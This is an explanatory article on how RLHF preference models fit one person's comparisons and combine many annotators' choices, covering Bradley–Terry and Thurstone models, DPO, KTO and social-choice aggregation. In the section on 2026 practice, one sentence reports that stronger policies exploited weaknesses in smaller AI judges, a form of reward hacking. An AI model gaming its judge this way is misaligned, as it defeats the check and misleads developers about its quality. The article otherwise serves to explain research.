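# Preference models in learning from human feedback: fitting one person's choices and combining many people's

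## How human comparisons become a training signal

A preference model is a statistical model of what people prefer, fitted to choices they have made. Developers of large language models use preference models to turn human judgment into a score that a computer can optimise. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a function that scores any response, then train the language model further to produce responses that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

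Most people recognise a good answer when they see one, but nobody can fully specify what makes a good answer to an arbitrary question. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say this is why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is appealing. The annotators who supply the comparisons are often paid workers from online platforms, and they do not always agree. Giving each response a single score therefore requires some way of combining their conflicting preferences. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how many people's preferences combine into one decision, has examined ways to do this since the 1950s, and it provides most of the tools for evaluating how RLHF handles disagreement.

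### From a comparison to a trained policy

The process starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over possible responses, called a policy. The model before preference training is the reference policy.

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, written for a seven-year-old. The developer samples two responses from the reference policy and shows both to an annotator, who picks one. The developer records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not how much better the chosen response was or why.

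Developers next train a reward model, a function that assigns a single score to each response to a prompt. They often build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a layer that outputs the score. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under an assumed relationship between scores and choices. This is usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores.

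In the last stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point. For one prompt, write r(y) for the reward of response y, π(y) for the probability that the new policy gives it, and π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference policy. Training looks for the π that maximises

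average of r(y) under π − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and averages this quantity over prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies coincide, and it grows as the new one favours responses that the old one rarely gave. The weight λ sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and an unpenalised policy can collapse onto one high-scoring answer. (They write β for this weight, and Halpern and colleagues write 1/β. Calling it λ leaves β free for a different quantity, how reliably people pick what they prefer.)

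The problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula gives the optimum because the objective can be rewritten as λ log Z minus λ times the divergence between π and the formula's policy. Since Z does not depend on π, the objective is highest when that divergence is zero, which means π equals the formula's policy.

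The trained policy is the reference policy with each response's probability reweighted by exp(reward/λ). Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. With λ = 1, the response with the higher reward ends up with 73% of the probability. With λ = 0.1, the odds in its favor are about 22,000 to 1. A small λ therefore turns a slight lead in reward into near-certainty in the output. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor when the reward is fitted can grow this way.

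Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the explicit reward model. Z runs over every possible text, so estimating it is expensive, and the formula is hard to use as it stands. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around and solved for the reward:

r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z

Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers one response then depends only on the two policies, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Each training step makes the preferred response more probable and the other less probable, and the step is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the language model could degenerate. DPO, which keeps the weighting, did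 at least as well as the older procedure at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue in their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF and assumes the same choice model. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the two methods produce the same policy, so DPO treats dissenting annotators' choices the same way RLHF does.

### Where comparisons stand in 2026

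Developers now use other sources of reward alongside human comparisons. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, and developers train directly on the result. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses a response on each criterion, and the marks are combined into one score. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training. The drawback of rubrics, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that they depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

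Laboratories differ in how much of the older method they keep. DeepSeek's developers report in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that they dropped the conventional reward model. Their policy also acts as the judge, scoring responses using rubrics, and needs only a small set of human annotations. NVIDIA kept RLHF for some purposes. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it ran one broad stage of reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, then trained more than ten specialist models and distilled them into one. It trained the chat specialist through repeated rounds of RLHF with an AI judge that compares pairs of responses. NVIDIA built a larger judge because stronger policies had increasingly exploited the weaknesses of smaller judges. The RLHF data for another NVIDIA model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), still include two collections of human preferences.

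Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a written constitution as the target of post-training and lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's paid crowd workers. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning for reasoning but does not mention human comparisons. The section is only three short paragraphs long, so this omission is weak evidence that OpenAI did not use them.

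All this narrows the problem of disagreement but doesn't remove it. Annotators don't need to vote on whether a program passes its tests, but they may well disagree about whether an answer about immigration is fair. If a rubric or constitution covers that question, the people who wrote it had to take a position. Halpern and colleagues regard a constitution as itself the product of aggregating people's views, at a higher level.

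### Disagreement and noise

The same tally of seven comparisons in ten favouring response A over response B can arise in different ways. One annotator may have judged the pair ten times, found it close, and picked A seven times. Or ten annotators may have judged it once each, with seven who would always pick A and three who would always pick B.

A developer should respond differently to the same 7–3 split depending on whether it comes from one wavering annotator or ten settled ones. With the single annotator, the three votes for B are slips or passing moods, and more data will average them out. With ten settled annotators, those votes are accurate reports, and more data will only confirm that 30% of people prefer B. A policy that always answers A therefore suits the single annotator well enough but fails three people in ten every time they ask.

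As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, standard RLHF methods assume that human choices reflect one true reward function, plus noise. Under that assumption, annotators are interchangeable. This does little damage where people largely agree. Where they disagree because of background or conviction, fitting the reward function amounts to counting votes, whether or not anyone intended it to.

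### Voting terms and a small game

In voting terms, the annotators are voters and the responses are options. The voters' rankings together form a preference profile. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns a profile into one ranking, score or choice.

In a simple example, five voters rank three answers to a prompt that asks for a colour. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. The majority margin of one option over another is the share of voters who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. Blue has a margin of 20 percentage points over red (60 against 40) and the same over green. Blue is therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others.

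The Borda count, which scores an option by how often voters prefer it to the others, gives a different winner. Red wins all five of its comparisons with green and two of five with blue, for a total of seven out of ten. Blue wins six out of ten and green wins two. Red comes first because no voter ranks it last, even though three of the five voters prefer blue. Neither rule is wrong, since one follows majorities and the other rewards broad acceptability. The difference matters here because fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward to pooled comparisons acts much like a Borda count.

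A Condorcet winner need not exist. Divide the voters into three equal groups with these rankings:

| Group | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Second third | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Last third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A, by 2/3 | B, by 2/3 | C, by 2/3 |

Even when every voter's preferences are consistent, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than itself.

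When majority preferences form a cycle, the winner can depend on the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, puts A first. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, A over B, and keeps the other two, which puts B first.

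Game theory handles a cycle by randomising. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player picks a strategy without seeing the other's, and whatever one gains the other loses. A strategy may be a probability distribution over moves. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both play each move a third of the time. Here the moves are the options in the table, and the payoff is the majority margin. A player who always names A loses to one who always names C. A player who names each option a third of the time breaks even against any opponent, and the equilibrium is for both players to do this. With the five colour voters, both players name blue at equilibrium. A language model can carry out a randomised verdict directly because it already draws its responses from a distribution. In research on learning from comparisons,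 a von Neumann winner is a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy.

### How training differs from an election

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how preference training differs from an election. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and voting theory often assumes that each voter ranks them all. In preference training, the paper treats each pairing of a prompt with a response as an option, so the options are effectively unlimited. Each annotator sees a tiny sample of them, each option reaches few annotators, and nothing guarantees which annotators judge which options. The annotators also may not represent the people who will use the system. Finally, an election picks a winner, while training has to produce a function that can score options no annotator has judged.

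When each annotator judges only a few of the pairs, it is hard to tell noise from disagreement. If each annotator judges only one of the three pairs in the table above, the data show a 2/3 majority on each pair but not whether any annotator is consistent. A population of identical people who each choose inconsistently, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time, would produce the same data.

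To bring voting theory closer to this setting, Dai and Fleisig propose describing every option by a list of features and every voter by the weights they put on those features. A voting rule then becomes a function that scores any point in the feature space, including points no voter has seen. Because the aim is no longer to choose a single winner, some familiar requirements have no clear equivalent, such as a rule against ties or a rule that an option ranked first by most voters must win. The function can still be required to respect unanimous agreement, so that if every voter prefers one option to another by some margin, it scores the preferred option higher by that margin.

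With one prompt and a handful of responses, learning from comparisons closely resembles voting, and theorists often work in that setting because it isolates the aggregation rule. A real reward model also has to generalise, and Halpern and colleagues distinguish generalising to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population. They add that people interact only with the trained policy, which may not share the reward model's good aggregation properties. Generalisation also makes a comparison different from a ballot, because one annotator's judgement on a question about tax changes the weights of a shared network, and therefore the scores of responses to questions that no annotator judged.

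## Fitting a model of one person's preferences

People do not always make the same choice when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot responses a second time after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of the 29 they had marked "slightly better". With so few comparisons, chance could explain that difference, but it is in the expected direction, since close calls should be less reliable.

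If all the pairs were equally hard and every change of mind was a full reversal, a repeat rate of 68% would mean people picked the response they preferred 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A model of one person therefore has to describe both what the person prefers and how reliably they choose it.

### Utility plus noise

A random utility model gives each response y a fixed utility u(y), a number for how good it is to this person. Each time the person reads a response, their impression of it equals u(y) plus a new random error, and they choose the response that makes the better impression. They pick A over B whenever the error on B minus the error on A is smaller than u(A) − u(B). The chance of picking A therefore depends only on this utility gap, and the distribution of the errors determines how fast that chance rises as the gap grows.

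The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced this idea in 1927. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* he called the observer's inner reaction to a stimulus the "discriminal process", and left open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s, their difference has standard deviation s√2, and

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (s√2))

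where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. According to Thurstone, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, the law applies ideally to one observer who makes several hundred judgments of each pair.

The Bradley–Terry model comes from a different error distribution, the Gumbel, which is skewed to the right and has the cumulative distribution function exp(−e^(−t)). Write d for the gap u(A) − u(B), and suppose the error on A is t. A wins if the error on B is below t + d, which happens with probability exp(−e^(−t−d)). Averaging over all values of t gives

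P(A over B) = ∫ e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)) · exp(−e^(−t−d)) dt

Substituting v = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−v(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, which equals

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the logistic function, written σ(d). If the errors are divided by β, the same steps give σ(βd), where β is the choice sharpness.

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are hard to tell apart. If a person picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds to get 4 × 7/3, or 9.33 to 1, for A over C. That is a probability of 90.3%, while Thurstone's model predicts 91.4%. It would take thousands of judgments to distinguish the two. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) attribute the preference for Bradley–Terry's logistic curve to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.

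Sun and colleagues also interpret the errors as differences between annotators, each of whom chooses deterministically but has a personal bias. The randomness comes from drawing an annotator at random. They note that the same model follows if each annotator's judgments are random instead, so the formula alone does not distinguish noise from disagreement between annotators.

Gumbel errors also give a simple formula for rankings. If the person sorts several responses by their noisy impressions, response y comes first with probability exp(u(y)) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all the responses. Once the winner is removed, the same formula applied to the remaining responses gives the probability of each one coming second, and so on down the list. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole ranking. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which reduces to Bradley–Terry when there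 are two responses.

R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without assuming any noise distribution. His choice axiom requires the odds of picking one option over another to stay the same regardless of which other options are available. If no option is certain to win or lose, the axiom implies that each option has a positive weight and that people choose options in proportion to their weights. The logarithms of these weights are the utilities. People violate the axiom in known ways, which the next section covers.

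### The likelihood and its gradient

Fitting runs the model backwards, from choices to utilities. Write r(y) for the estimated score of response y. The probability of all the recorded choices is the product of σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the comparisons. Taking the negative logarithm gives the loss that training minimises:

L = sum over comparisons of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

Let p be the probability the model gave to a choice that the person actually made. That comparison contributes −(1 − p) to the slope of the loss in the winner's score and +(1 − p) to the slope in the loser's. A choice the model already expected barely moves the scores, while a surprising one moves them a lot. Adding up every comparison that involves y gives

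∂L/∂r(y) = predicted wins of y − observed wins of y

At the minimum the slope is zero, so every response's predicted wins equal its observed wins.

Suppose one person compares each pair of three responses ten times. A beats B 8 times, B beats C 7 times, and A beats C 9 times. With all scores at zero, the model predicts an even split in every pair, which gives each response ten wins. The actual totals are 17 for A, 9 for B and 4 for C. Each score's slope is its predicted wins minus its actual wins, so the slopes are −7, +1 and +6. Subtracting a tenth of its slope from each score gives 0.7 for A, −0.1 for B and −0.6 for C. Repeating the step brings the predicted wins into line with the actual wins.

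| Response | Observed wins | Predicted, all scores zero | Predicted after one step | Predicted at the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 10 | 14.8 | 17 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 9.3 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 5.9 | 4 |

In the fitted model, A scores about 1.38 above B, and B scores about 0.84 above C. The expected number of wins is 7.98 for A over B, 6.98 for B over C and 9.02 for A over C. A's expected total is therefore 7.98 + 9.02 = 17, B's is 2.02 + 6.98 = 9, and C's is 0.98 + 3.02 = 4. Under Plackett–Luce, the same scores give a 51% chance that this person would rank the three in the order A, B, C.

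The condition constrains total wins but not the results of individual pairs. If A had beaten B 9 times, B had beaten C 8 times and A had beaten C 8 times, the totals would still be 17, 9 and 4, so the fitted scores would be the same. They would fit those choices less well, with the predicted number of wins in each pair off by about one.

Halpern and colleagues trace the condition to Ernst Zermelo, whose work on tournaments came more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently, as did Ford. The equations generally have no closed-form solution, so software solves them by iteration. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives a general method in which each iteration replaces the likelihood with a simpler function that lies below it and touches it at the current scores, then maximises that function to get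 the next scores.

### What one person's choices leave open

Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. With many prompts, each prompt has its own free constant, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows. A person may love both responses to one prompt and dislike both responses to another, but comparisons within each prompt can't reveal that difference. This doesn't harm policy training, because the constant cancels there.

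The data also don't fix the scale of the scores, because they determine only the product of choice sharpness β and the utility gap. A fitted gap of 1.38 could come from a utility gap of 1.38 with β = 1 or from a gap of 0.69 with β = 2. A careful person with mild preferences can therefore make the same choices as a careless person with strong ones. This matters little for one person, because doubling every score has the same effect on the trained policy as halving the penalty weight λ, which developers tune anyway.

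A person who never wavers is harder to fit. If response A wins all twenty of its comparisons, the best fit would give A a 100% chance of winning each one, but the logistic function reaches 100% only at an infinite gap in scores. Each increase in A's score therefore improves the likelihood a little, and the fit never converges. Ford proved in 1957 that a finite fit exists only if, for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other group at least once.

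Regularisation restores a finite answer. The usual form adds (μ/2) times the sum of the squared scores to the loss, which amounts to assuming beforehand that scores lie near zero. It also settles the free constant by making the scores sum to zero. However, the fitted probabilities then depend on μ as well as on the data. If a person has compared two responses once and chosen the first, the model fitted to that one choice gives the first response a 66% chance of being chosen again with μ = 1, 89% with μ = 0.1 and 98% with μ = 0.01. Fitting can also become arbitrarily slow as the prior assumption weakens, as *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) shows.

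### From a table of scores to a neural network

Real preference data is closer to the example with one comparison than to the example with thirty. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The Arena data they describe covered 130 models with over 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A table of scores would also have no entry for a new response.

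Developers therefore make the score a function of the text. In the simplest version, which statisticians knew by 1973, the score is a weighted sum of the response's measurable features. Fitting it is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function, but the loss stays the same. All prompts share the network's parameters, and personal reward models, described in a later section, extend this sharing across users.

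Sharing weakens the first-order condition in the weighted-sum version, where predicted and observed totals have to match only for each feature, rather than wins for each response. If length is a feature, the total length of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones must equal the difference the model predicts. If a response is good in a way no feature captures, the model can keep predicting that it will lose, however often the person picks it.

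Sun and colleagues proved that a network can still recover the true reward, up to an additive constant, as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the features and that few comparisons have nearly certain outcomes. The second assumption matters because such comparisons reveal little. The information one comparison gives about the difference in reward between two responses is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better response. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so pairs that lopsided need about 25 times as many comparisons for the same precision.

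Close pairs have a drawback too, because annotators get more of them wrong. Sun and colleagues addressed this by comparing responses to different prompts, since such responses tend to differ more in quality. This is mathematically valid when scores depend on shared features. In their simulations it produced better reward models, especially where the two responses to each prompt were alike. The simulated annotators were themselves reward models, though, which can score any response. A person may have no settled answer when asked whether a sonnet is better than an explanation of mortgage interest.

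### Alternatives to the Bradley–Terry form

The Bradley–Terry loss trains a reward model to predict how often the person would choose each response. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict this if it is only used to pick the best of several candidates. It only needs to rank them correctly, which any increasing transformation of the true reward does.

An alternative method ignores which responses were compared with each other. It labels every chosen response a win and every rejected one a loss, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the text, and uses the predicted log-odds of a win as the reward. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to beat a random opponent, and any off-the-shelf classifier will work.

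More than 12,000 experimental runs compared Bradley–Terry models with classifiers, using six base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model stood in for the annotator, with noise added to make 5% to 38% of its labels wrong. Each fitted reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the existing reward model scored that response. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as more labels were wrong. Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

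Ten people who contradict themselves in a third of repeated comparisons have a noise level well above 10%, so the classifier's advantage could well carry over to human data. But the test favoured the classifier in one respect, because picking the best of 500 uses only the order of the scores. RLHF with a drift penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/λ), so the gaps between scores also matter, and a reward model with the right order can still give the wrong policy. For example, stretching the gap between A and B from 1.38 to 5 doesn't change their order, but with λ = 1 and equal starting probabilities, it raises the odds of A over B in the trained policy from 4 to 1 to about 150 to 1.

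Another option is to ask for ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both ratings and comparisons on the same responses, so the two methods could be tested fairly against each other. A model trained to predict helpfulness on a five-point scale scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs with a known better response. The plain Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5. Ratings have the advantage of placing responses to different prompts on one scale, which fixes the constants that comparisons leave free. But they are also coarser. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons gave the best results.

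The Bradley–Terry form is thus a reasonable default that developers can replace. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a broader family of probabilistic reward models.

### Ratings of strength

The simplest way to learn how strongly someone prefers one response to another is to ask. Wang and colleagues had annotators mark the better response as slightly better, better or much better, coded as m = 1, 2 or 3, and tried two ways of using m. The margin loss replaces the score gap d with d − m, which pushes the gap for a "much better" pair beyond 3. The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which is the same as counting a "much better" choice three times. The margin loss scored 91.5, no better than ignoring strength, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. The margin loss assumes that one step on the annotators' scale equals one unit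 of reward, and nothing in the data supports that.

However, each of these labels came from several people. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the final label was the average of the three closest answers, so a 3 meant both that the annotators agreed and that they felt strongly.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. It applies Plackett–Luce to comparisons instead of responses. The method sorts a group of one annotator's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, then fits response scores so that the gaps between the two responses in each comparison follow that order. Only the order within a group counts, so it does not matter if one annotator says "clearly better" more readily than another. With one comparison per group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry. The paper tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged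 each pair and marked their preference as clear or slight. Using each annotator's own strength labels added 0.6 points on a successor to RewardBench, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators, which one person's labels cannot provide, added 3.0 points.

### Response times

People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. The drift-diffusion model from psychology makes this precise. While the person deliberates, evidence for A over B follows a random walk that drifts upwards at a rate equal to the utility gap d. The person picks A when the evidence reaches a barrier at a, and B when it reaches −a. A higher barrier means a more cautious person. The model implies

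P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad))

average decision time = a · tanh(ad) / d

The first line is the Bradley–Terry model with choice sharpness 2a, so more caution makes choices more reliable. The second line adds new information. If we code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(ad), and dividing it by the average time gives d/a. Choices alone reveal only the product ad, but adding times reveals d and a separately. This sets the scale that comparisons leave open, in units of the noise in that person's deliberation.

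Decision times help most when a preference is so strong that the person's choices hardly vary. With a = 1, the person picks A 98.2% of the time if the gap is 2 and 99.97% if it is 4, so ten comparisons will usually come out ten to nil in both cases. But the average decision time halves, from 0.48 to 0.25. Using decision times also keeps the fitted gap finite for a person who always makes the same choice. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds the same pattern in theory and simulation, with decision times adding little when preferences are weak.

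The simple ratio requires an average response time for each pair, but preference data usually contain each pair only once. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) first fit a rough model of the times, then use a loss designed so that small errors in that model have almost no effect on the estimated rewards. They prove that, when rewards are a weighted sum of features, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if only choices are used, but only polynomially if response times are used too.

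However, nearly all the support comes from simulated decision-makers, and a method built on the drift-diffusion model should do well on data generated by that model. Sawarni and colleagues generated both choices and times from the model, including in their test on half a million images. The 2024 bandit paper started from three datasets of real people's choices and times, but fitted the model to each participant and then simulated the participant.

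Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times were of no use on real judgments of text. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences and write justifications, which may have obscured how long they spent deciding. Long responses also take longer to judge, even when the verdict is obvious. Better-designed data collection might change the result, but *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) reports that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times.

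## Where the choice model misdescribes a person

The Bradley–Terry model allows for random errors in a person's choices, which average out over many comparisons, but not for systematic ones. Suppose an annotator judges each response y by u(y) + b(y), where u is how good the response really is for them and b is a bias, such as a tendency to overrate confident prose. The fitted reward then converges on u + b, and no number of comparisons can separate the two terms.

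### When the other options matter

The standard counterexample to Luce's choice axiom is a commuter choosing between a car and a red bus. Adding an otherwise identical blue bus should split the bus trips between the two buses and leave the probability of driving unchanged. But the axiom fixes the odds between the car and the red bus, so the probability of driving falls. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for text. Someone equally likely to prefer dogs or cats picks "dog" over "cat" half the time. Offering "feline" as a third answer should leave the share for "dog" at half, but under the axiom it falls to a third.

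This can reverse a learned reward. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of annotators to choose between answers to a factual question. They prompted it to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time, which usually favoured GPT-4's own answers, and a concise one 30% of the time, which usually favoured GPT-3.5's. When each query had one answer from each model, the fitted reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each query had three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, its accuracy fell below 50%. The 70% was split among the three GPT-4 answers, about 23% each, so the single GPT-3.5 answer scored highest with 30%. A mixed crowd or one person who sometimes wants brevity could produce these choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) groups both cases under "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data.

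Adding an inferior option can also change which of two items people choose. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the classic 1982 experiment by Huber and colleagues. Some people choose between two items that differ in, say, quality and price. Others choose among the same two plus a decoy that is clearly worse than one of them, which leads more people to choose that item. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018) describes the compromise effect, in which a buyer who favours a cheap product over a better one may switch when a more extreme option makes the better one the middle choice. *DeepHalo* (2026) models such effects by adding corrections to each option's own utility, one for each other option present, one for each pair of other options, and so on.

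These problems do not affect most preference data, because each query shows only two responses. Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is not pronounced when developers fit a reward to pairs and then optimise it. Other uses of the same pairs still fail, such as inclusive learning, which fits the policy's own probabilities to the choices to give each view its share of the output. Suppose 60% of choices favour an idea with 10 possible phrasings, and 40% favour an idea with 100. The more popular idea gets only 13% of the output, because the method balances individual phrasings rather than ideas.

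A pair can also mislead when the person couldn't judge both options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't assess the cheaper product and takes the one in flashy packaging. A learning algorithm that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper values packaging. A reward model would be misled in the same way by an annotator who can't check either of two proofs and picks the one with tidier formatting.

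### Judging behaviour by the sum of its rewards

For tasks with many steps, such as driving, developers show people two short clips of behaviour. The usual model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends. In their example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost less reward so far, but the researchers expect most people to prefer the second.

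They propose scoring each clip by its regret. Where chance plays no part,

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

V is the highest total reward that can still be earned from a given situation. Regret is zero if every move in a clip was the best available. The chance that the person prefers clip 1 is σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1).

To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. On held-out comparisons, the average loss was 0.62 for the sum model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Neither model predicts individual choices well, but the regret model improves on chance by nearly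 twice as much. The regret model also led to a near-optimal policy more often when trained on fewer than a hundred comparisons. With several hundred, both models always did. If anything, the test favored the sum model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random moves.

The regret model can also distinguish between aims that the sum model cannot. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference between the totals of two equally long clips, so the sum model predicts the same choices with or without it. But the constant can change the best policy. With a reward of −1 per step, the best policy heads for the goal, and with +1 it avoids the goal forever. The regret model predicts that people with these opposite aims would choose differently.

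The regret model assumes that people can recognise good play, which is easier once they have been taught the rules. For a single chatbot reply, the two models make the same predictions, because both responses start from the same prompt and end the exchange. Their predictions differ when someone judges one turn of a longer conversation or part of an agent's work.

### Gains and losses

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments with monetary gambles, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In their 1992 data, the median person weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a training method on this idea. It needs no comparisons, only a mark of good or bad for each response. The value of a response is

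w₊ · σ(k(r − z₀)) if the mark is good

w₋ · σ(k(z₀ − r)) if the mark is bad

where r is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and the reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy overall. The constant k sets how quickly the value levels off. The weights w₊ and w₋ set how much good and bad responses count, and training maximises the average value.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0 to 53.5, even though both methods learned from the same preference data.

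This isn't evidence that annotators are loss-averse. KTO sets w₊ and w₋ equal by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that, with balanced data, it usually works best to weight good responses 1 to 1.5 times as heavily as bad ones. Halving w₊, which makes bad responses count twice as much as good ones, cut the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5. The researchers suggest that weighting bad responses more heavily may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

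The shape of the curve seems to matter more, since replacing it with a straight line cut the reasoning score to 6.1. Because the curve flattens at both ends, an example whose label strongly contradicts the current policy barely affects training. This protects against mislabelled data, but it can also prevent the model from learning correct examples that are hard to learn.

### Answers without a preference behind them

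All these models assume that the annotator has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumption is often wrong. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on issues where they hold no opinion, and they call such answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording can produce a different answer.

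Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. They used a language model's numerical representations of meaning to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

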